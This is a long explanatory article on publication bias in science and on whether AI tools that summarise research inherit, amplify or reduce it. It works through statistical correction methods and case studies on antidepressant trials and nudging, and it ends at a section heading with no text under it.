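# Whether AI literature synthesis inherits or amplifies publication bias

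## Publication bias and the AI tools that summarise research

Publication bias is the difference between the findings of published studies and those of all studies conducted, which arises because a study's results affect whether it is published. A team that tests a drug and sees a clear benefit will usually write a paper about it, while a team that sees no benefit often moves on to other work. Journal readers then see only the first trial, so the drug looks better than it is. Researchers have complained about this since at least 1959, and many call it the "file drawer" problem because the unpublished studies stay in researchers' files.

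Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now summarise research on request. A user can ask whether a treatment works and get a paragraph or a long report with many citations. Much of the models' information about science comes from published text, and when they search for more, they mostly find published text. Their summaries might therefore reproduce the publication bias in journals, amplify it or reduce it.

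### One trial, four distortions

An invented trial helps to distinguish publication bias from several related biases. Suppose a hospital team tests a new sleeping pill on 200 people with insomnia, giving half of them the pill and half a placebo. Before starting, the team registers a plan to measure minutes of sleep per night after eight weeks as the main outcome, and also to record night-time waking, daytime alertness and dizziness. At week eight the pill group sleeps six minutes longer than the placebo group, with a p-value of 0.48. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the pill did nothing, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The team therefore has a null result, meaning one that shows no statistically significant effect. That doesn't prove the pill useless, since a trial of this size could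 easily miss a small benefit.

The team reanalyses the data. The analyst leaves out 19 people in the pill group who skipped doses, uses the week-six results instead of the week-eight results, and gets a difference of 19 minutes with a p-value of 0.03. This is p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a p-value crosses the threshold. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* lists other versions, such as re-running experiments, dropping experimental conditions and rounding p-values down. P-hacking is hard to police partly because each choice can have a respectable reason.

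Night-time waking did not change and dizziness was more common on the pill, so the team leaves both results out when it writes the paper. Publishing a study without some of its results is called selective reporting of outcomes. Training slides from Cochrane (2021), a global network that prepares reviews of health research, give a sense of how often this happens. Where a study lacked results for a review's main outcome, reviewers suspected selective non-reporting in 50% of cases for benefits and 63% for harms.

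The paper's table shows 19 extra minutes of sleep at a single time point and no change in alertness. The abstract's claim that the pill "restores healthy sleep" is therefore spin, wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data support.

Publication bias affects whether a paper is written at all. The team submits its manuscript because it now has a significant result. A second team at another hospital ran the same trial, kept to its registered plan, found no significant effect and never wrote it up, so the more careful trial is missing from the literature.

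A careful reader can undo some of this damage. When a paper spins its results, the real numbers are still there beyond the abstract. Comparing the paper with the registered plan will show that week six has replaced week eight and that dizziness is no longer reported, but it won't recover the missing values. The unpublished trial leaves at most a registry entry. An AI tool that works from text has the same limits. Better reading can help it deal with spin, but can't recover results that were never written up.

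### How large the bias is

Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of every study that researchers ran, published or not. Such lists are rare. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose survey experiments to TESS, reviewers choose among the proposals, and a survey firm runs the selected experiments on representative samples of American adults. Every experiment in the archive had therefore passed peer review, and had an adequate sample, before anyone saw a result. Franco and colleagues took 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, looked for a paper from each, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. This left 221 usable cases.

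Of these experiments, 22% had null results, meaning that the data failed to support most or all of the hypotheses. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any editor saw a manuscript. Among experiments that were written up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication. Of 26 researchers who explained by email what had happened to a null result, 15 had abandoned it because they thought it unpublishable and nine had given it lower priority. The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples, after their TESS experiments produced null results.

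Franco and colleagues relied on the researchers' own descriptions of their results as significant or not. They also counted studies rather than comparing effect sizes (the magnitude of a difference or association, on a scale that allows studies to be compared), so the 40-point gap can't be used to calculate how much published effects are overstated. TESS is also a small, well-funded part of social science, though Franco and colleagues argue that the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, since winners of a competitive grant have more reason than most to publish whatever they find. Their data are also getting old. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, looked at later TESS projects and found that researchers still leave insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

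Another approach is to compare ordinary papers with registered reports, for which reviewers assess the plan of a study and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

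This gap is huge, but the researchers chose which format to use. They may save registered reports for ideas they doubt or for re-tests of other people's findings, which would lower the success rate even without any bias. So 44% is not an estimate of how often psychologists' hypotheses are true. Registered reports also discourage both p-hacking and the file drawer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Scheel and colleagues say only that a reduction in publication bias, in false positives or in both is "a plausible factor".

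The widest survey is the weakest evidence about publication bias in particular. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched 10,837 journals for papers that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant of it, sampled 2,434 of them across 20 disciplines, and recorded whether each reported support for its hypothesis. Overall, 84% reported full or partial support, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry.

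A high share of positive papers may simply mean that the hypotheses were true. Fanelli argues that the differences between fields are not explained by statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Power is typically low in the social and behavioural sciences and relatively high in physics and chemistry, so on power alone psychologists should report more null results than physical scientists. They report fewer. Either psychologists pick hypotheses that are more often true, or they have more freedom in how they analyse, interpret and publish. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they contain no unpublished studies. Fanelli also scored the papers himself while knowing which field each came from, though an untrained assistant agreed with him on 18 papers out of 20.

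*A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes Fanelli's later count of 4,656 papers, in which the share of positive papers rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. The absolute number of negative papers did not fall over that period.

A much larger study, *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026), used language models to extract data from 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals. Among articles that use statistics, fewer than 2% have abstracts that report only null findings, and over 90% highlight at least one significant result. Yet most tests in the field have low statistical power, so most should produce null results. The study uses a simple model of this gap to estimate that a significant result is between ten and a hundred times as likely to be published as a null one.

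That is far above anything in the TESS data, where a strong result was about three times as likely to be published as a null one. Part of the difference arises because Briggs and colleagues count abstracts rather than whole studies. An abstract that leads with one significant finding and omits several null ones counts as positive, so their estimate includes the effects of p-hacking and selective reporting as well as studies that were never published. They say they can't separate what authors do from what journals do. The upper end of their estimate also depends on assumptions about statistical power and how many of the tested effects are real. The factor of three is probably the better guide to how often whole studies from a well-run programme go unpublished, while the larger figures describe what a reader of abstracts sees.

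### Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

Summaries of research were prone to bias long before language models. An expert who writes a review from the papers at hand can unknowingly pick the ones that support their own view. The standard remedy is a systematic review, in which reviewers search for, select and appraise all studies on a question using a method fixed in advance. The *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook for reviewers (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in health research. Reviewers first write a protocol setting out the question and the criteria studies must meet. Then they search, apply the criteria to everything they find, extract the data, judge each study's risk of bias and draw conclusions. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

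Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of several studies into one pooled estimate. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain that most methods are variations on a weighted average. In the commonest simple version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which is the expected random error of its estimate and is larger in small studies. The pooled effect is then

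sum of (estimate × weight) ÷ sum of weights.

For example, if a small trial of the sleeping pill finds 20 extra minutes of sleep with a standard error of 10, its weight is 0.01. If a larger trial finds 5 extra minutes with a standard error of 5, its weight is 0.04. The pooled estimate is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 0.05, or 8 minutes, which is much closer to the larger trial's result than the plain average of 12.5 minutes.

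The meta-analysis formula doesn't account for trials that the reviewers never found. Deeks and colleagues list reporting biases among the reasons why a meta-analysis can "mislead seriously", and pooling many biased studies can make the problem worse, because the estimate becomes more precise without becoming more correct. Reviewers try to reduce this bias by searching trial registries and other sources of unpublished trials, and statisticians have methods for estimating what is still missing.

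### Three ways an AI system summarises a field

The simplest way for an AI tool to summarise research is from memory. Someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini whether a treatment works, with web search switched off, and the model answers from what it learned in training. There is no list of included studies or explicit weighting behind the reply, so nobody can check which trials shaped it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that a model trained mostly on positive results inherits a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. The argument is plausible, but Lee only outlines a possible experiment and does not report one.

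In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers using documents found by a search as well as what it learned in training. The system turns the question into a search, ranks the papers or abstracts it finds, and passes the top ones to the model, which writes a summary with citations. Elicit and Consensus work this way for academic papers, and general chatbots do something similar when they search the web. Readers can check the cited papers, but it is harder for them to notice papers that the search missed or ranked too low.

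An AI agent goes further and runs a whole review. The model plans the work, writes the searches, decides which studies qualify, extracts the numbers, sometimes runs a meta-analysis and then writes the report. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini do this loosely, without a fixed protocol, and researchers have been testing stricter pipelines that follow the stages of a systematic review. Older review software, such as Rayyan, ASReview, Covidence and DistillerSR, handles particular stages, especially screening titles and abstracts, while people run the review.

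Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in early 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, the best recent survey of these tools. They found 222 articles that evaluated such tools, more than half of them from 2024. The articles covered 65 tools. OpenAI's GPT models, including ChatGPT, featured in 70 articles, Claude in 16, Rayyan in 13, ASReview in 12 and Gemini in 8. These counts show which tools researchers test, and only indirectly which ones people use. Screening of titles and abstracts was the most common subject (61.7% of articles), followed by data extraction (26.1%). Most of the articles measured technical performance, such as the share of relevant papers that a tool caught. Few tested a tool in a real review, and only one was a randomised trial. All the articles predate the models of late 2026.

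The appeal of AI tools is their speed. Harasgama and colleagues cite an estimate that an average systematic review takes 67 weeks, and studies in which automated tools helped to finish one in days or weeks. On 3 December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* reported on a paper in which academics at Oxford and Imperial College London claim that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, though human oversight would still be necessary for accuracy.

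### Inherit, amplify or reduce

Suppose researchers have run many trials of the sleeping pill, and across all of them the pill adds an average of 5 minutes of sleep. The published trials alone show an average gain of 15 minutes, so a meta-analysis that accurately combines them overestimates the effect by 10 minutes.

Suppose the average effect is 5 minutes across all the trials conducted, but 15 minutes across the published ones. An AI summary that reports 15 minutes inherits the bias. One that reports 20 amplifies it, perhaps because the search favoured the most striking papers or because the model repeated the spin in an abstract. One that reports 8 reduces it, perhaps because the tool found unpublished results in a registry or discounted small trials with suspiciously large effects. The amplification ratio is the error of the AI summary divided by the error of a faithful pooling of the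 published studies, so it is 1 in the first case, 1.5 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Calculating it requires a number from the summary, and many AI summaries give only a phrase like "moderately effective". It also requires knowing what all the conducted trials found, which nobody knows in most fields.

That last requirement is easy to overlook because people usually check a summary by comparing it with its sources. Someone who checked the 15-minute summary this way would find every trial and number reported correctly, but a doctor who relied on it would still expect three times the benefit that the pill delivers.

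Briggs and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their political science project. When checked against answers that experts had agreed on, their language models matched or beat trained research assistants at extracting what the articles reported. But a reader who took that output at face value would conclude that political scientists are nearly always right. To see that something was wrong, the researchers had to consider how often tests with so little power should fail, which they could not learn from the abstracts.

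## How missing studies distort a pooled result, and how statisticians correct for it

Suppose 1,000 teams each run a trial of the same treatment, and the true effect is 0.20 standard deviations of the outcome (d = 0.20). Each trial has about 100 participants, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.20. Every trial that finds a significant benefit gets published, along with one in five of the rest. That five-to-one advantage is somewhat larger than the three-to-one gap in the TESS archive and at most half of what Briggs and colleagues estimate for political science.

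A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. In these trials the z-statistics form a bell curve centred on 0.20 ÷ 0.20 = 1, with a standard deviation of 1. A trial is therefore significant only when its estimate is, by chance, at least 0.96 standard errors above the true effect. The probability of that is 1 − Φ(0.96) = 0.169, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

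The trials that cross the threshold have had good luck, so their average is too high. When a standard bell curve is cut at c, the part above the cut has an average of φ(c) ÷ (1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the curve at c. For c = 0.96 this comes to 0.252 ÷ 0.169, or 1.49 standard errors. The significant trials therefore average

0.20 + 0.20 × 1.49 = 0.50.

The part below the cut has an average of −φ(c) ÷ Φ(c), or −0.30 standard errors, so the other trials average

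0.20 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.14.

| Result | Trials conducted | Average estimate | Trials published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 169 | 0.50 | 169 |
| Not significant | 831 | 0.14 | 166 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.20 | 335 |

A meta-analysis of the published trials weights them equally because their standard errors are equal. Its pooled estimate is (169 × 0.50 + 166 × 0.14) ÷ 335, or 0.32. The 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 19 times out of 20, runs from about 0.30 to 0.34. This estimate is very precise but 60% too high, even though every team ran its trial properly and reported it honestly.

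In this example the amplification ratio is

(summary − truth) ÷ (published pool − truth) = (summary − 0.20) ÷ 0.12.

A summary that mentions only the significant trials, and so reports 0.50, has a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio is negative when a summary overcorrects and reports a value below the true one. It also becomes unstable in fields with little publication bias, where the denominator is close to zero.

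### Why the correction needs an assumption

An analyst who knows the publication rates can undo the damage exactly. Each published non-significant trial stands for five that researchers conducted, so it gets a weight of five:

(169 × 0.50 + 5 × 166 × 0.14) ÷ (169 + 5 × 166) = 0.20.

Using the same 335 papers, an analyst who wrongly assumes that half of the non-significant trials were published will use a weight of two and get 0.26, which removes only half of the error. An analyst who assumes that one in ten was published will use a weight of ten and get 0.17, which is slightly too low.

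The papers contain some information about which answer is right. If every trial has the same true effect, the estimates on each side of the threshold should be spread in a predictable way, and an analyst can work backwards from that spread. But the average of the significant trials changes little with the true effect. It is 0.47 when the treatment does nothing, 0.50 when the true effect is 0.20, and 0.55 when it is 0.40, so it takes dozens of significant trials to tell these cases apart.

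Correcting for missing studies is harder when true effects differ between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. A shortage of low estimates might then mean that researchers hid their poor results, or that few of the treatments worked poorly. To choose between these explanations, an analyst has to assume something about the distribution of true effects, how publication works, or both, and these assumptions differ between correction methods.

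### Methods based on study size

A **funnel plot** shows each study as a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Precise studies should cluster near the average while small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty. The plot would not help with the 335 trials above, since they all have the same standard error and would lie along a single line. A funnel can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing studies. Small trials may recruit sicker patients or deliver a treatment more carefully, and so have larger true effects.

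**Egger's test** replaces the eye with a regression, in which more precise studies count for more:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error + random error.

If b₁ differs significantly from zero, the funnel is asymmetric. The test can't distinguish publication bias from other causes of asymmetry, and it often misses bias when there are few studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* warns that both the plot and the test are often underpowered, and cites simulations that favour applying a correction regardless of what the plot and test show.

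**Trim-and-fill** tries to put the missing studies back. It ranks the n studies by their distance from the pooled estimate and adds up the ranks of those on the high side, a total called T. In a symmetric funnel T should be about n(n + 1) ÷ 4. A common version of the method estimates the number of missing studies as

k = (4T − n(n + 1)) ÷ (2n − 1).

The analyst removes the k highest estimates, recalculates the centre and repeats these steps until k stops changing. The analyst then restores the removed studies, adds an invented mirror image of each on the low side, and pools them all. This works if the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme low results. In the example, however, the missing trials average 0.14, which is far from extreme, so mirror images of the highest estimates are a poor substitute for them.

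**PET-PEESE** starts from the idea that a study with no random error would need no luck to get published, so the analyst can extrapolate to a standard error of zero. PET, the precision-effect test, uses Egger's regression and takes b₀ as the corrected effect. PEESE, the precision-effect estimate with standard error, uses the square of the standard error instead:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error)² + random error.

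The usual rule is to take the PET answer unless it is significantly above zero, and to switch to PEESE if it is.

The method uses two regressions because the bias in significant results changes with study size in different ways, depending on the true effect. If the true effect is zero, significant estimates average 2.34 times the standard error, which is a straight line through zero, so PET is right. If the true effect is 0.20, significant trials with a standard error of 0.20 overstate it by 0.30, and those with a standard error of 0.10 overstate it by only 0.08. Halving the standard error cuts the bias to about a quarter, which is the pattern PEESE assumes. From those two groups, PEESE gives 0.20 and PET gives 0.06. But if the PET estimate isn't significantly above zero, the analyst following the rule keeps the 0.06. The method also fails when all the studies are about the same size, because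 there is no trend to extrapolate, and it gives misleading results when small studies have larger effects for real reasons.

### Methods based on significance

A **selection model** describes directly how a study's chance of publication depends on its p-value. In a simple version, significant results have a relative chance of 1 and the others have an unknown chance w. The model then gives the probability density of a published estimate as

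w(p) × f(estimate) ÷ the average of w(p) over all possible estimates,

where w(p) is the relative chance of publication at that p-value, and f is the density that estimates would have if everything were published. The usual choice for f is a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + (standard error)², where τ measures heterogeneity. Software searches for the values of μ, τ and w under which the published results are most probable. With enough of the trials from the example, it would find an effect near 0.20 and a w near 0.2, the one-in-five rate.

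Estimating w requires some published non-significant results, and the worst-affected fields have hardly any. The analyst can instead fix w at several plausible values and see how much the pooled estimate changes. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) cites an extensive simulation study that recommends this kind of use, as one part of a sensitivity analysis rather than the only source of a corrected estimate. The assumption that true effects follow a bell curve is another weakness. P-hacking is also a problem, because it changes the results themselves as well as which of them get published.

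**P-curve** ignores non-significant results altogether. If a treatment does nothing, significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, while a real effect makes them bunch up near zero. To estimate the effect, the analyst tries out different values of θ, the true effect, and for each study calculates the chance of a z-statistic at least as high as the one observed, given that it was significant:

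(1 − Φ(z − θ ÷ standard error)) ÷ (1 − Φ(1.96 − θ ÷ standard error)).

At the right θ, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. P-curve doesn't require an estimate of how many null results are missing, but it relies on the limited information in the significant ones. When true effects vary, it estimates the average effect behind the significant studies, which is higher than the average across all studies. P-hacking can create a cluster of p-values just below 0.05 and lower the estimate.

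**Z-curve** also uses the significant z-statistics, but it estimates how replicable the findings are. It fits a mixture of bell curves, each cut off at 1.96, to the z-statistics and uses the mixture to estimate the studies' statistical power. This gives an expected replication rate, the share of significant results that would be significant again in an exact repeat, and an expected discovery rate, the share of all conducted studies that should have been significant. In the example, half of the published trials are significant, but the expected discovery rate is 17%, so many nonsignificant trials must be unpublished. Estimates of the expected discovery rate can be very uncertain because they extrapolate from visible studies to unseen ones.

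**Robust Bayesian meta-analysis**, or RoBMA, avoids picking a single method by averaging over many. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the full version, which has 36 models. The average effect is either zero or not, true effects either vary or don't, and there are nine options for publication bias, consisting of no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE. Models that predicted the published data better get more weight, and the final estimate is

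sum over all models of (probability of the model given the data × its estimate of the effect).

The method also produces Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means the data were ten times as probable with the effect as without it. In that paper's example of precognition (the supposed ability to sense future events), the unadjusted evidence overwhelmingly favours the effect, but after adjustment the Bayes factor is close to or below 1.

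*Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) presents RoBMA as a set of menu options in JASP, a free statistics program, so the method is no longer hard to run. But averaging across models only protects against errors that some of the models avoid. If they all assume that true effects follow a bell curve and the effects don't, the average will also be wrong, whether a statistician or a language model runs the analysis.

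### How well the corrections work

Statisticians usually test these methods on simulated studies, where they set the true effect themselves. The best-known comparison is *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (Carter and colleagues, 2019). It tested seven methods in 432 scenarios that varied the effect size, heterogeneity, number of studies and severity of bias, according to Replication Index's *Review of “Correcting for Bias in Psychology”* (2025). Trim-and-fill and ordinary random-effects meta-analysis (a weighted average that allows for heterogeneity) did especially badly when there was publication bias. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, which draws on one of the co-authors, reports that both methods had false-positive rates approaching 100%, meaning they would almost always report an effect where none existed.

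When there was no publication bias, however, ordinary random-effects meta-analysis beat all the corrections, even with some p-hacking. The co-author thinks publication bias is absent only when every study is a registered report. Corrections can also overshoot. In simulations that extended the work of Carter and colleagues, Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) found that p-hacking made every correction method's estimates 0.1 to 0.2 too low. An error of that size could erase the effect in the worked example.

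Since no method is best in every scenario, the common advice is to run several and see whether they agree, but often they don't. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) criticizes papers that do this for often reaching no clear conclusion, and argues for checking which method's assumptions fit the data. Correction can change the estimate substantially. For ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs out with use, an uncorrected meta-analysis gave an effect of 0.6, while a corrected one and credible replications suggest less than 0.1.

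*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) points out that statisticians tend to introduce a new method with a simulation they designed themselves, which gives them an incentive to pick conditions that favor it. The paper proposes shared sets of simulated data on which anyone can test any method, and presents a prototype for publication bias built from four sets used in earlier studies. An October 2026 version of the paper reports the results.

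The unadjusted methods had confidence intervals that excluded the true effect far too often. All the methods except RoBMA had such high false-positive rates that a significant pooled effect is little evidence that the effect exists. A non-significant pooled effect was more informative, because the methods seldom miss real effects. P-uniform*, a relative of p-curve that also uses non-significant results, gave erratic results when a simulated literature had few or no non-significant results. Bartoš is one of RoBMA's developers, so its good results warrant some caution, although the simulated data came from other people's studies and anyone can rerun the analysis.

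*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) tests how well correction works when the goal is to predict the next study's result. It weights studies to account for their chance of publication, much as in the worked example. Across 81 simulated scenarios, correction removed most of the upward bias in the forecasts. Under strong publication bias, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the new result less than 85% of the time. But in scenarios without bias, the correction weights were all exactly 1, so the method seems to have been given the right publication rates, which nobody analysing a real field has.

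A tougher test compares meta-analyses with new studies that couldn't have been affected by publication bias. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication. In each replication, many laboratories followed one plan registered in advance and reported the result whatever it was. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases, and the meta-analytic effects were on average almost three times as large as the replication effects. Kvarven and colleagues also tried three corrections (trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model), but these did not substantively improve the results.

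This result is the strongest reason to doubt that statistics alone can fix the published record, but it doesn't show that publication bias caused the whole gap. A meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment and many populations, while a replication project repeats one version, which may be a weak one. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* and argued that the gap remains unexplained. If real differences between studies account for some of it, we shouldn't expect a correction for publication bias to remove that part.

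### Antidepressants and the regulator's files

Antidepressant research is one of the few fields where the missing studies can be counted. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state their methods in advance and hand over the results, good or bad. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

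The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. The other 36 were negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and only three were published as failures. A reader of the journals would conclude that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

Pooling the results published in journals gave an effect size of 0.41, while pooling everything in the FDA's files gave 0.31. The drugs still beat placebo, but the journals overstated their benefit by about a third overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

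The files also show where the error came from. Using the FDA's numbers, Turner and colleagues found an effect of 0.37 for the published trials and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap came from missing trials, and the other 0.04 from articles that reported better numbers than the FDA's. Nine of the 11 articles that presented a failed trial as a success omitted its original main result. A method that only adds estimates for unpublished trials won't correct errors in the published ones.

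The missing trials were similar in size to the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, which makes them harder to detect with methods that look for gaps among small studies. The amplification ratio can still be calculated here because the FDA's total is available. An AI summary that gave the effect as 0.36 would have a ratio of 0.5. The FDA files cover only approved doses and trials run before approval, so even this benchmark is limited to the evidence that the companies submitted.

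Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, half the earlier gap. Articles reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11%. The remaining distortion came entirely from two of the drugs, including vilazodone, which had five unpublished negative trials. When the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared, though this also removed some of the less successful results. New laws on trial registration, lawsuits and bad publicity probably all contributed to the improvement. An AI summary of newer antidepressants therefore starts from a less biased literature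 than a summary of older ones.

### The dispute over nudges

There is no complete record of studies on nudges, which are changes to the way choices are presented, such as making one option the default. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Their funnel plot was lopsided and Egger's test was clearly positive. They then used selection models with fixed publication rates, which don't require an estimate of w. The average fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate publication bias and to 0.03 (0.08 in the corrected version) when they assumed severe bias. They thought the funnel plot only partly supported the severe case, and kept the average unadjusted for publication bias as their main result.

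Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, ran RoBMA on the same data and estimated an average effect of 0.04. The Bayes factor was almost exactly 1, meaning that the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect. Many of the studies had contributed several related estimates, which the method couldn't handle at the time, so the team repeated the analysis with only the most precise estimate from each study. This gave 0.11, with weak evidence for an effect. For nudges that provide information, the evidence was 34 to 1 in favour of an average effect of zero. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

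*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the data. Two were the Andrews–Kasy selection model and WAAP, which averages only the studies with adequate statistical power.

| Analysis of the nudge data | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 |
| Fixed selection model, moderate bias | 0.31 |
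| RoBMA, most precise estimates (Maier and colleagues) | 0.11 |
| Fixed selection model, severe bias | 0.08 |
| Trim-and-fill (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.08 |
| WAAP (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.07 |
| RoBMA, all estimates (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 |
| Andrews–Kasy (Szaszi and colleagues) | −0.01 |

Mertens and colleagues confirmed in their reply that publication bias is an issue, according to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*. Most of the argument since then has been about whether averaging the effects of different nudges is meaningful. The blog Data Colada argued that it isn't, with or without correction for bias, because the studies are too different. Maier and colleagues partly agreed. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they wrote that they would now put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, since their analysis had never shown that all nudges fail. They still think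 the average is useful to a government deciding whether to use more nudges in general, and they estimate that only 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3 after accounting for bias.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, September 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the corrections, disputing their assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive, with many close to zero and a long tail of large ones. A selection model can fit this pattern with a bell curve centred near zero, but then about half of the true effects must be negative. Hardly any negative estimates appear in the data, so the model implies that researchers hid them. The pattern fits equally well if most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. In that case, there is little hidden evidence and the true average is well above zero. The published data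 cannot show which account is right, which is the same difficulty as in the worked example.

Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index and helped to develop z-curve, prefers a new version of the method that is fitted only to the positive results and doesn't assume the bell curve. It gives an average of 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This figure measures something different from those in the table, because it leaves out any nudges that backfired. Of the positive results, 66% were significant, against an expected discovery rate of 46%. The interval around that expected rate runs from 17% to 73%, so his analysis can't rule out a large file drawer.

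This uncertainty also affects any judgement of an AI summary. Suppose a chatbot's summary gives 0.20 as the average effect of nudges. If the true effect is 0.04, the amplification ratio is 0.4 and the chatbot has removed more than half of the bias. If the true effect is 0.31, the ratio is −0.9, so the chatbot has overcorrected and is almost as far from the truth as the uncorrected average.

The best outside evidence comes from two "nudge units", teams that run trials for governments. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete record of 126 trials by these units, covering 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units' records. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective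 publication and low statistical power in the academic studies. That supports a small but positive average effect. But it doesn't give the true value for the studies Mertens and colleagues pooled, because only 7% of the trials DellaVigna and Linos analysed would have met the Mertens team's inclusion criteria.

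## What a model learns from the published record in training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training process then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns regularities that help it predict text, including that the experiments reported in scientific papers usually work.

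In the worked example, 17% of the 1,000 invented trials found a significant benefit, but half of the published ones did. A model that learned to predict the published papers perfectly would give a new trial of the treatment a 50% chance of finding a significant benefit. It would also overestimate the average effect by as much as the published papers do, so its amplification ratio would be 1. A model that learned more from abstracts than from full papers could be more biased, since abstracts tend to present the significant results first.

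Training text also includes a lot of criticism of papers, such as reports of failed replications, news of retractions, blog posts on weak studies, and textbook chapters on publication bias. A model trained on the work of Turner and colleagues has some information about antidepressant trials that were never published in a journal. So a model could learn both what papers on a topic usually report and how far to trust them. The wording of a question might affect which of the two shapes the answer.

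The two kinds of text conflict on ego depletion. In the best-known early experiment, from 1998, students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the biscuits kept going for about 19. Many more positive papers followed, producing the uncorrected meta-analytic effect of 0.6. In 2016, 23 laboratories followed a shared plan to run one version of the experiment with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

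A model that went by the number of papers would still estimate the effect at 0.6, while one that gave more weight to the joint replication would estimate it at roughly zero. However, articles about psychology's replication problems often mention this failure, so a chatbot that is sceptical about ego depletion may only be repeating well-known criticism. A harder test would use a finding with an equally inflated literature that nobody has tried to replicate, because the training text would contain no warning about it.

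### Lee's proposed tests

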